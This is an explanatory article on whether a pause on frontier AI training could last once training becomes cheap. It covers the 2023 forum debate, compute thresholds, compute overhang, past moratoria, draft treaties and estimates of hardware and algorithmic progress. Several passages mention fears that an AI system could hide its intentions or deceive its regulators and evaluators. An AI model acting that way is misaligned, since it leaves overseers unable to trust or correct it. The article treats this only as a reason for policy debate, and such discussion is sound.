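# Would an AI pause be temporary? The debate, and the problem of enforcing limits once training is cheap

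## The 2023 pause debate and the argument that a pause must end

An AI pause is a rule that stops the training of AI systems above some level of computing power or capability, for a set time or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known in the spring of 2023. Supporters hope a pause would allow time to research how to make AI systems safe, to set up laws and regulators, or to let the public decide whether to build such systems at all. Opponents doubt that governments could agree on a pause, or expect it to do harm. People within both camps disagree about whether governments could maintain a pause once they had imposed it. Many who debated this in 2023 thought they could not, because the computers needed to train a dangerous system would eventually become too small and too common to police.

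### From the open letter to the forum debate

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the week before. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also asked for regulators able to track large pools of computing capacity. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The institute lists Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, first in its sample of prominent signatories.

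Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was too little. Writing in TIME (2023) a week later, he argued that a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, and that solving the safety problem could take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years the field had taken to reach its current capabilities. He wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wanted states to be ready to enforce it by force. He also called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, which governments would lower over the years because more efficient training algorithms would make a fixed limit less effective.

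In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on these proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Three essays appeared on 16 September and others followed at about one a day, and participants could comment on each other's work. Eleven people had agreed to take part, as individuals and not for their employers. The index of EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists essays by nine of them: David Manheim, Nora Belrose, Thomas Larsen, Zach Stein-Perlman, Rob Bensinger, Matthew Barnett, Holly Elmore, Quintin Pope and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory. Most worked at small AI research or policy organisations; Elmore campaigned full-time for a pause.

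Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the debate's closing summary, *Pause For Thought* (2023), on 10 October. He noted that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might be able to destroy the world. They still disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help. Most participants posted an essay and left, and the liveliest argument took place in the comments under Belrose's essay against pausing.

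### Alexander's five kinds of pause

Alexander found some agreement on how a pause would work. Governments would ban "frontier" models, for example those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. They would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that didn't join the pause. Beyond that, he sorted the positions into five kinds.

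A *simple pause* starts immediately and lasts for a fixed period, which is what the open letter's signatories had requested. Nobody in the debate defended it. AI companies probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not delay them. Alexander also saw two ways it could do harm. First, chips would keep improving while training stood still, and when the pause ended companies could use all the accumulated improvement (called compute overhang) at once, in one jump that leaves researchers no chance to learn from intermediate systems. Second, careful companies and countries would obey the pause while careless ones caught up.

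A *surgical pause* depends on timing. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, goes better when researchers have advanced models to experiment on, so the best time to pause is just before dangerous AI arrives. The best length is slightly less than the lead over the nearest rival. If the West is two years ahead of China, Alexander wrote, the right pause lasts 1.9999 years. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is.

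A *regulatory pause* lasts until governments have built an agency to examine new frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Alexander associated this version with Manheim and Larsen. He thought that regulators predictably err toward caution and block good things along with bad ones, and that people who fear extinction might accept this tradeoff.

A *total stop*, which Bensinger was the main person to defend, appeals to people who expect AI systems to deceive their regulators or to be too dangerous even to test. The goal in the discussion under his *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023) is a global pause of several decades.

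Belrose held the last position, *no pause*. She argued that alignment research was going well and needed stronger models, and that a pause would push development into less careful hands. She also warned that a pause would get harder to enforce every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

These kinds overlap more than their labels suggest. Elmore objected in an email to Alexander that campaigners like her mostly wanted one long pause, in which alignment research might succeed, or regulators might get to work, or people would at least stay alive if alignment proved impossible. Manheim's proposal is also hard to classify. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), he asked countries to pass laws that would ban, from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body had not reviewed. He described the moratorium on each dangerous type of model as indefinite, meaning that it had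 no fixed or predictable end date, but not permanent, because experts could relax the rules as they came to agree that certain systems were safe.

### Why Alexander expected any pause to be temporary

Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop that worked for more than a few years, and he named three obstacles.

Countries outside the agreement can keep working. Participants can deny them chips, which slows them a little, but in time they will make adequate chips of their own. Stopping them then requires either a very unlikely diplomatic agreement or coercion, and coercion between great powers risks a wider war.

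Suppose a government let only a few heavily regulated companies own computers bigger than a laptop. In 2023 this would have stopped everyone else from training a good AI, since even a cluster of laptops wasn't enough. But training algorithms improve every year. If the research continues, a laptop will eventually be enough to train what now takes a data centre, though that may be decades away.

*Hardware progress.* The laptops improve too.

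Governments can plausibly control supercomputers, at least within their own borders. Once almost any computer is powerful enough to build the AI, Alexander saw only three options: ban computing altogether, restrict it to ever more primitive machines, or accept that someone will build the AI. He still thought a total stop might delay it by a few decades.

The argument is usually stated in the form he gave it near the end of his summary, among some thoughts of his own. He reported that most participants agreed that "a pause would necessarily be temporary". There is no easy way to enforce a pause once people can train an AI on a laptop, he wrote, and governments "won't have the stomach for hard ways" unless arguments about existential risk become much more widely accepted. Quotations tend to drop that last condition. To give a rough idea of the delay, he used an online forecasting tool that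 put the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction, at 2040. The most drastic restrictions on computing that he could enter moved it only to 2070.

"Most participants agree" is Alexander's reading of nine essays and their comment threads, and it is fair to some of them. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gave the fullest version of the reasoning and concluded that holding a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Bensinger granted that a limit on computing power that is very likely safe today could be unsafe tomorrow. Manheim's moratorium is temporary in another sense, since it ends when experts judge a type of system safe. Alexander's remark about laptops applies only to a pause that ends because people can no longer enforce it, not to one they lift because it has done its work.

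Alexander was not certain that a pause must end. He pointed out that Californian governments have come close to banning new houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a police state. Barnett answered by email that the comparison fails because a ban on housing can tolerate exceptions, while a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same system in Switzerland. Alexander replied that he still believed no pause could last for decades, but that given the historical record he had to say "maybe". He suggested that annoying rules might slow progress in chips and algorithms so much that training AI on a laptop never quite became possible.

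### Training compute and why rules attach to it

Nearly every version of a pause relies on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Computing power, or compute, is one of the three inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. During training, a program processes a huge quantity of text, images or other data and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so more weights or more data mean more operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second.

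In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order, no longer in force, that required American companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of that time, performs at best about 10^15 FLOP/s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions a cluster of 20,000 such chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would together perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s and take about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. By the same paper's estimate, the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. A gaming computer that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 32,000 years to perform the same number of operations.

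This is why people who want to regulate AI development often start with chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Big training runs are detectable, since they need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of power and an industrial building with heavy cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. And very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply chain is still narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production.

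Algorithms and trained models are harder to control, because anyone can copy them easily and a government can hardly withdraw an idea once researchers have published it. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failure to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute has another advantage for a pause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before building it, and that the data centre operator may be able to check the figure. A model's capabilities can be tested only once it exists, and by then the training run that the pause was meant to prevent has already happened. The report also notes that compute is a poor guide to risk, because it leaves out how widely people use a model, and that improvements in algorithms may force regulators to update their limits very often.

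Koopmanschap and Barten define a *compute threshold* as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. It is expressed either as a total in FLOP, which applies to a training run, or as a speed in FLOP/s, which applies to a cluster of machines. Thresholds already exist in law, though not as bans. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), authorities still depend on companies to report their own figures. Advocates of a pause would turn such a threshold into a ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper subtitled "Building the Pause Button", takes this approach but concedes that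 compute is only an indirect proxy for danger.

### The argument in five premises

Alexander compressed the case for temporariness into two sentences. Written out in full, with the steps he left implicit, it runs as follows.

1. A pause works by limiting compute. Governments forbid training runs above a threshold and police the chips that such runs require.
2. The compute needed to train a system with a given dangerous capability keeps falling, and it goes on falling during the pause.
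3. It eventually falls so far that the training fits on a personal computer, meaning a machine that one person can buy and run at home.
4. From then on governments can enforce the pause only by hard measures: control over ordinary computers or private research, or force against states outside the agreement.
5. Governments will not adopt those measures.

Therefore the pause ends, whether or not anyone has found a way to make the technology safe.

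Two separate trends carry the argument from premise 2 to premise 3. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a capability requires, and better hardware increases the number that a home computer can perform. Training fits on such a machine when

C ≤ S × T,

where C is the training compute required in FLOP, S is the speed the machine can sustain in FLOP/s, and T is the number of seconds its owner will wait. For the gaming computer above and a wait of one year, S × T comes to about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the dangerous capability took 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be a factor of roughly 32,000. Algorithms that were ten times more efficient and home computers that were ten times faster would together close it by a factor of a hundred. The 10^26 is only a stand-in, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability takes, or whether C has a floor somewhere above what a home computer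 can deliver.

Premises 2 and 3 are technical claims about algorithms and chips, and measurements can count for or against them. Premise 2 is also partly political, because the pace of improvement during a pause depends partly on what the pause forbids. A rule against large training runs would still let researchers refine their methods on small ones and chipmakers build faster chips, but governments could write a broader rule. Premise 1 describes a policy choice made for technical reasons. Premise 4 is mixed. Engineers and intelligence agencies would have to work out how small a computer must be to escape detection, but calling a measure "hard" is a judgement about how much intrusion or danger people ought to bear. Premise 5 is entirely political, and in Alexander's version it holds only as long as most people are not convinced that AI could kill them.

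None of the five premises contains a date. All of them could be true of a pause that lasted thirty years, which is about the longest Alexander could get from his forecasting tool. The argument hardly matters for a surgical pause of two years, which would end long before anyone could train a dangerous system at home. It matters a great deal to Yudkowsky, who thought the safety problem might need thirty years or more, and to anyone who wants a pause to last until a condition is met rather than for a fixed time. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that set such a condition, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

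## How a pause might end

In Alexander's laptop argument, a pause ends because enforcement fails. A pause can also end on a fixed date or once someone knows how to build advanced AI safely, or it can collapse because a rival catches up. These endings have different causes, so someone can expect one and doubt the rest.

### Four endings, and a pause without one

The simplest way to end a pause is on a set date, but a company that knows the date can prepare for it. Manheim pointed out, in the comments under *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, that AI companies would spend a six-month pause building infrastructure and curating datasets for their next big models.

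A pause can instead have an exit condition, as Manheim's moratorium does. Nobody can know its length in advance.

A pause could also end through failed enforcement, if the ban remains law but people train the forbidden systems anyway and nobody stops them. How soon this happens depends on how small a training run the authorities have to find. *Cruxes for overhang*, written by Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that monitoring every run above 10^26 FLOP is much easier than monitoring every run above 10^20. Any given threshold also gets harder to police as the world's computing power grows, unless monitoring improves too.

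A government might also abandon a pause that is working at home because a country outside the agreement is catching up. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* points out that an American moratorium would have no force in other countries, where companies would carry on. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calculated how quickly the gap could close. One estimate is that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, which would lengthen both periods.

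A government may also just change its mind, or lose in court. Leaving those accidents aside, a pause ends at the earliest of four moments:

T = min(T_date, T_condition, T_enforcement, T_rival),

where each term is the time at which that ending would arrive, and a term is infinite if it never would. Most people who want a pause hope that T_condition is the smallest. The argument in five premises concludes only that T_enforcement is finite. Whether enforcement fails before or after researchers have learned to build safe systems is a separate matter, and the argument leaves it open.

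Barnett briefly considered a permanent pause in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. A world government that kept AI away for centuries might teach its people to see technological stasis as natural, until some other disaster killed them. He did not find this particularly plausible. Few people in these discussions want a permanent pause. A commenter under *Deconfusing pauses*, a forum post that compares a long moratorium with slower development, thought that a moratorium of decades could be very good, "but only if we eventually lift it". Alexander gave a gloomier reason for not wanting a permanent pause in *Pause For Thought*. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but thought that a world without AI had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within a hundred years.

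### Who expected which ending

Alexander's report that "most participants agree" deserves a closer check, because the participants explained themselves further in comments and emails.

Barnett comes closest to the view Alexander described, though he also thought a pause could easily last longer than its makers intended. When a commenter suggested that a strong taboo might sustain a pause without a police state, Barnett agreed that this was possible, even for many decades, but thought it unlikely.

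Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which opposed any pause, described several ways one might end. She thought enforcement would steadily weaken and that progress in countries outside the pause would limit how long it could serve its purpose. She also expected the decision to lift the pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research, and thought the pausing countries might quarrel over the timing, perhaps violently.

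Stein-Perlman favoured policies that resemble a pause and did not think they had to be indefinite to be good. He considered a global totalitarian state extremely unlikely, since people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause first. In an email to Alexander, he worried that the United States might notice China catching up and drop the pause early. He hoped for a pause that would last through the arrival of human-level AI. The final progress towards it would come from better algorithms or small permitted increases in compute, so companies could never make a sudden jump.

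The other three did not predict failure. Bensinger called his pause of several decades a workable path to survival. Manheim expected experts to relax his moratorium step by step, but in a comment on Barnett's essay he added that restrictions should continue "forever" on any type of system that is not "pretty rigorously provably safe". Elmore went furthest, because she wanted a long pause and there would be no reason to lift it if alignment never works.

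Alexander's sentence is therefore true in a weak sense, since none of the six predicted a permanent pause. Of the others, mainly Barnett and Belrose share his reason, that training will eventually be possible on a laptop. Stein-Perlman relies more on the fifth premise, that governments will not accept hard enforcement. Bensinger and Manheim accepted that compute limits have to change as algorithms improve, but they treated this as a problem for the regulator to manage.

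The durations they offered mix hopes with predictions. Bensinger's goal was a pause of several decades. Manheim wrote after the debate that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, which was longer than he had thought possible. Barnett doubted that anyone could hold a pause for more than a few decades by ordinary means. Alexander's thirty years refer to a delay in AI's arrival, from 2040 to at most 2070, and not to how long any law would last. All of these are guesses from 2023, and nobody calculated when enforcement would fail.

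### Barnett's case that a short pause may become a long one

Barnett worried more that a government would start a pause for a few months and never end it than that a pause would be too short. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. By this he meant legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable expiry date and that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with governments leaving developers alone. He defined advanced AI as a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 per hour of thinking. A ban that delayed such systems by twelve years and then collapsed would count, so his estimate is compatible with Alexander's view that every pause ends.

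Barnett saw three routes to this outcome. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law because they fear AI as they fear human cloning. They could impose a short moratorium and keep extending it, as Germany did with its three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. His example was nuclear energy in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990. A commenter disputed this last example, blaming high costs more on badly managed construction than on regulators, and Barnett admitted he knew little about the question.

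Barnett thought a temporary moratorium would be hard to lift because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many people in the debate feared that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination, and tests of its behaviour cannot rule this out. He doubted that companies could supply proof within decades, or perhaps even centuries, if the law demanded it. Other groups, such as workers who expected AI to take their jobs, would have their own reasons to keep the ban. He claimed only that a short pause might become indefinite, not that it probably would.

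One commenter thought even 10 per cent was absurdly high. The commenter argued that ten powers could plausibly build advanced AI, and that if each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to pause, the chance that all ten agree is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Another replied that the decisions are not independent, since every government can see the same evidence about AI and most would dislike a powerful technology that nobody can control. The second commenter is right that the probabilities can't simply be multiplied, but nearly every capable country would still have to take part, which makes the upper half of Barnett's range hard to defend.

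Manheim objected that Barnett had misunderstood what a moratorium is for. He expected research to continue during it, and governments to allow certain kinds of AI once experts concluded that they could be used safely in certain situations. He compared this with banning nuclear tests while letting laboratories study nuclear physics to build better power stations. He found it foolhardy to refuse to build a "stop button" because it might not be needed, since he thought nobody could build one later. Barnett answered that most people understand a moratorium to mean not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends, and that tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for one. Manheim later wrote that he still did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed that it was irrelevant. He is probably right, but reaching that agreement is the difficult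 part.

### What became of earlier moratoria

Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The first group included the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more transmissible or more dangerous in order to study them. The second included the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests and the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes. The history of these cases fits his two groups less neatly than he suggests.

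In effect, the moratoria on biological research ended on the condition that safeguards were in place. Scientists who had stopped splicing DNA between organisms met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules. The US government paused funding for gain-of-function research for more than three years and restored it in December 2017, once it had adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. These cases give Manheim some support. But biologists already had laboratories built to contain pathogens, and they could match the level of containment to the experiment. AI developers have no accepted equivalent for a system that may be trying to deceive them.

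The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed before a treaty could replace it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, and France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later, and in October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever tested. The treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left underground tests legal because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. An AI pause that followed this precedent would end when one party withdrew, and a partial ban on the activities that states could monitor would come later.

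Human cloning is the strongest case for a lasting ban. A commenter asked Barnett how many human clones had ever been born in a world without a police state. He replied that AI is different: several well-funded companies are already trying to build it, the rewards are larger and come sooner, and the chips also run video games, which nobody wants to ban. People also feel much less disgust toward software than toward cloning. The commenter answered that a ban would at first only need to cover huge concentrations of chips, and that a taboo would have had years to take hold before the ban had to reach consumers. The related ban on editing inheritable genes has survived a violation, which a ban on dangerous AI might not. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The ban survived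 because two edited children do not threaten everyone else.

Germany turned a three-month moratorium into a permanent exit from nuclear power and closed its last reactors in April 2023. But German governments had planned this exit since the early 2000s, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima, so the moratorium returned the country to its earlier policy. This is weak evidence that temporary bans tend to be extended, though it shows that a shock can help an existing movement get what it wants.

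Barnett's second objection to Alexander's comparison with Californian housing was that people a century ago could well have imagined such a ban. The US Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, and opponents had warned at the time that it would greatly expand the government's powers, as it did. Alexander answered that people don't necessarily expect governments to use the legal powers they have. The United States could lawfully tax the middle class at 99 per cent, he said, but most people would be surprised if it did. He thought annoying rules were more likely than a global police state to slow AI for decades, unless an AI did something so alarming that governments overreacted. The exchange is most relevant to Barnett's third route, because a regulator can smother an industry without ever deciding how long to do so. However, it can do this only within its jurisdiction, and AI development, unlike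 housing, could move to a country such as Switzerland.

### Compute overhang

A pause that ends in any of these ways may leave a compute overhang, meaning unused capacity for larger training runs. A simple calculation shows how large it might become.

Suppose that a government caps training runs at C operations, the size of the largest run to date, and does nothing about chips. Belrose took the historical rate at which chips improved between 2006 and 2021, when the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. After t years, a company with an unchanged budget can afford a run of

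C × 2^(t/2.5).

This comes to 16C after ten years and 256C after twenty. The company cannot use the difference while the cap holds. If the cap ends after ten years, the company can immediately start a run sixteen times larger than anything anyone has tried. The new datasets and data centres that companies had prepared in the meantime would make the effective jump larger, as would better algorithms if researchers kept finding them.

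Without a pause, companies would also have reached 16C, probably sooner, but they would have passed through 2C, 4C and 8C on the way, with time to study each model and fix what went wrong. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI lay in sudden jumps, because after a jump researchers could not use well-understood models from one generation to help control the next. Regulators would also lose the chance to learn from the intermediate models. Manheim noted that governments usually take years to react, so a stronger response begun after a jump would probably come too late.

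The prospect of a jump also makes lifting the pause look more dangerous the longer it lasts, because the overhang keeps growing. Barnett thought a government might therefore keep extending a moratorium it had meant to be short. Manheim also argued that a government that has let a pause expire needs new evidence of danger to justify a stricter one, but that little will appear while progress is slow, so either the pause continues without new evidence or a jump provides it.

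This did not persuade Bensinger. He argued that if superhuman AI were three years away, humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time whether progress was smooth or sudden, so any delay that gave governments a chance to step in was worth having. Manheim answered that someone might reasonably prefer three uninterrupted years with a 50 per cent chance of keeping AI under control to a two-year pause and an eighteen-month rush with a 10 per cent chance, even though the second course lasts six months longer. Someone 99.95 per cent sure of doom would choose the pause for the extra six months. They disagreed here mostly about how difficult alignment is, so an exact figure for the overhang would not settle the dispute.

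The size of the overhang is uncertain. AI Impacts compares two simple models. In one, a paused laboratory returns to the level it would have reached anyway, and in the other it resumes at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. The truth is probably somewhere between them. A training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better for a team that completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. New models also speed up later progress by earning revenue, attracting investment and skilled staff, and helping with research. A pause interrupts all of this, so Belrose's factor of sixteen describes what a company could afford and may overstate how much better its first new model would be.

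Policy can shrink the overhang further. Governments could raise the ceiling in small steps, or replace it with safety tests for each large run, instead of removing it all at once. They could also restrict the development of better chips, although Belrose thought this would be politically much harder than restricting training, because so many industries and households use chips. She doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out, and pointed out that even a gradual one would make chips available for training faster than they would have improved without the pause. Governments can only phase out the ceiling if they still control it, so a gradual exit won't be possible if the pause ends because enforcement has failed or because a rival has forced a government to end it.

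### Conditions instead of dates

By 2025 the main proposals no longer specified how many months a pause should last. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, but no minimum or maximum length.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty against the "premature" creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. The agreement has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, and fundamental changes would need the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the two founders. A technical body could update definitions and thresholds, subject to the council's veto, and could authorise some specialised training runs, such as those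 for medical purposes. The treaty is meant to allow time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, but the summary contains no test for whether that research has succeeded.

The treaty's procedures make it easier to continue the prohibition than to end it. If Washington decided that the problem was solved and Beijing did not, the ban would stand. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The drafters evidently wanted to prevent one party's impatience from ending a pause, but their rules also let either founder block a justified end to the pause.

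Carlsmith prefers a series of approvals to a single pause with a single exit. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and the restrictions would continue to apply at the next. The standard could change with circumstances. If unapproved projects were catching up, for example, insisting on the original level of safety might do more harm than good. In the terms used above, he would let T_rival influence the condition itself, so that governments could choose when to move instead of waiting for a rival to force them. He expects that a large coalition could hold a pause for at least a few years, but doubts that one could last for decades, mainly because research into algorithms is hard to police.

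He also argues that advocates sometimes set the condition too high. During a delay, people die of diseases that safe AI might have cured, and civilisation remains exposed to other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. In a simple model, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk that safe AI would have removed in that year. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at about 0.75 per cent and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. A year of pause therefore has to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy for the first few years and less certain after decades.

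A government that followed this rule strictly would lift a pause while AI was still very dangerous if research had stopped making progress, because the rule depends on how fast the risk is falling and hardly at all on how high it is. Someone who rejects that result can instead require a fixed level of safety before the pause ends, but then has to accept that AI may never reach it.

### Who could certify that AI is safe

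Someone must decide whether developers have met each of these conditions. Scientific consensus is an unreliable trigger. Barnett predicted that at any time a large share of people would say there had not yet been enough alignment research, because people differ in how much risk they tolerate and how dangerous they think AI is. He wrote that if society ever goes ahead, it will do so against the wishes of many. The 2025 statement does not specify how broad a consensus must be or who would measure it.

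Carlsmith thinks safety cases could work within one country. A company that wants to take the next step would write a detailed argument, with evidence, that the step is safe, and submit it to a regulator that builds no AI itself. Governments already require something like this for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The company would have to reveal trade secrets, but a domestic regulator can keep them from competitors.

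This is much harder between rival states. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international body with Chinese staff, it would have to assume that its most valuable algorithms would reach Beijing. They might then reach secret projects running on chips that inspectors had missed, which would shorten the time the pause could be sustained. The parties could agree to share everything, but the leading country would lose its lead. They could instead drop the approval process and prohibit further development, but then the pause would have no planned end. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions but doesn't claim that either would work. Until the parties agree on an evaluator, there is no agreed way to judge whether the condition for ending the pause has been met, so its length depends on enforcement and on their rivals.

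## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How long a government can enforce a pause depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) cites estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to plan with, and much of the width comes from how researchers measured the decline.

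### Why better chips and better algorithms multiply

The price of a training run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. If algorithms cut the required compute by a factor a every year, and hardware raises the computation per dollar by a factor h, then after t years

cost(t) = cost(0) / (a × h)^t.

Matthew Barnett estimated in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million in 2023. Suppose that each year better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result to a third, and better chips cut the price of each operation by a factor of 1.4. A result that took 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would then cost about $240,000 after one year and less than $800 after five. With better chips alone, it would still cost about $186,000 after five years.

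*From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes a third factor, companies' spending on hardware, which has grown about 2.5× a year over the last decade. Multiplied together, the three factors increase "effective compute" by roughly 10× a year. That growth helps explain why the leading models have improved so quickly, but the figure doesn't apply to the laptop argument, which concerns someone whose budget stays the same.

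### What a dollar of computing buys

Matthew Barnett illustrated hardware progress with an imaginary ban. The price of computation, he wrote in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips ten times dearer, the price would have to halve n times to return to its old level, where

2^n = 10, so n = log2(10) ≈ 3.3.

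At two years per halving this takes 6.6 years, and at three years it takes 10. (Barnett's figure was an increase of 1,000 per cent, which makes chips eleven times as expensive rather than ten, and adds a few months.) The example assumes that chipmakers under the ban keep improving their products as fast as before.

More careful measurements give similar rates. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Most developers train their models on this type of chip. Computation per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and every 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Belrose based the rate she used for her overhang on this study.

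Data-centre chips have improved at about the same pace. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, compared leading chips after including server costs and correcting for inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 2.6 years. Under Barnett's hypothetical ban, chips would return to their old price in a little under nine years.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is higher. Performance for the average dollar spent on AI chips grew 49 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate the ban would be undone in under six years. But performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Three years with a single change of chip generation are a weak basis for a trend. The calculation also relies on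 the top speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which real training runs don't reach.

A rate of 1.3× to 1.5× a year covers most of this evidence, and *From AGI to ASI* gives about 1.5× for the last six decades. The rate for hardware is much less uncertain than the rate for algorithms.

### Two ways to measure algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a *compute-efficiency gain*, which is the training compute that old methods need to reach a given capability divided by the compute that new methods need to reach it. If a test score used to take 10^24 FLOP and now takes 2 × 10^23, the gain is 5. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because the gain includes better training data. For that reason, Epoch AI's 2026 review, published in a newsletter that gives its authors' personal views, uses the term "software progress" instead.

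The more direct method is to track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. A researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the first model that reached it, and then finds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The researcher then plots these models by date, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points form a rough line, and its slope gives the rate of progress.

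Aaron Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models released from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks, and calculated a separate rate for each level of the index. The median was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was 57×, which he rounded to 60×. Taking other research into account, he expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

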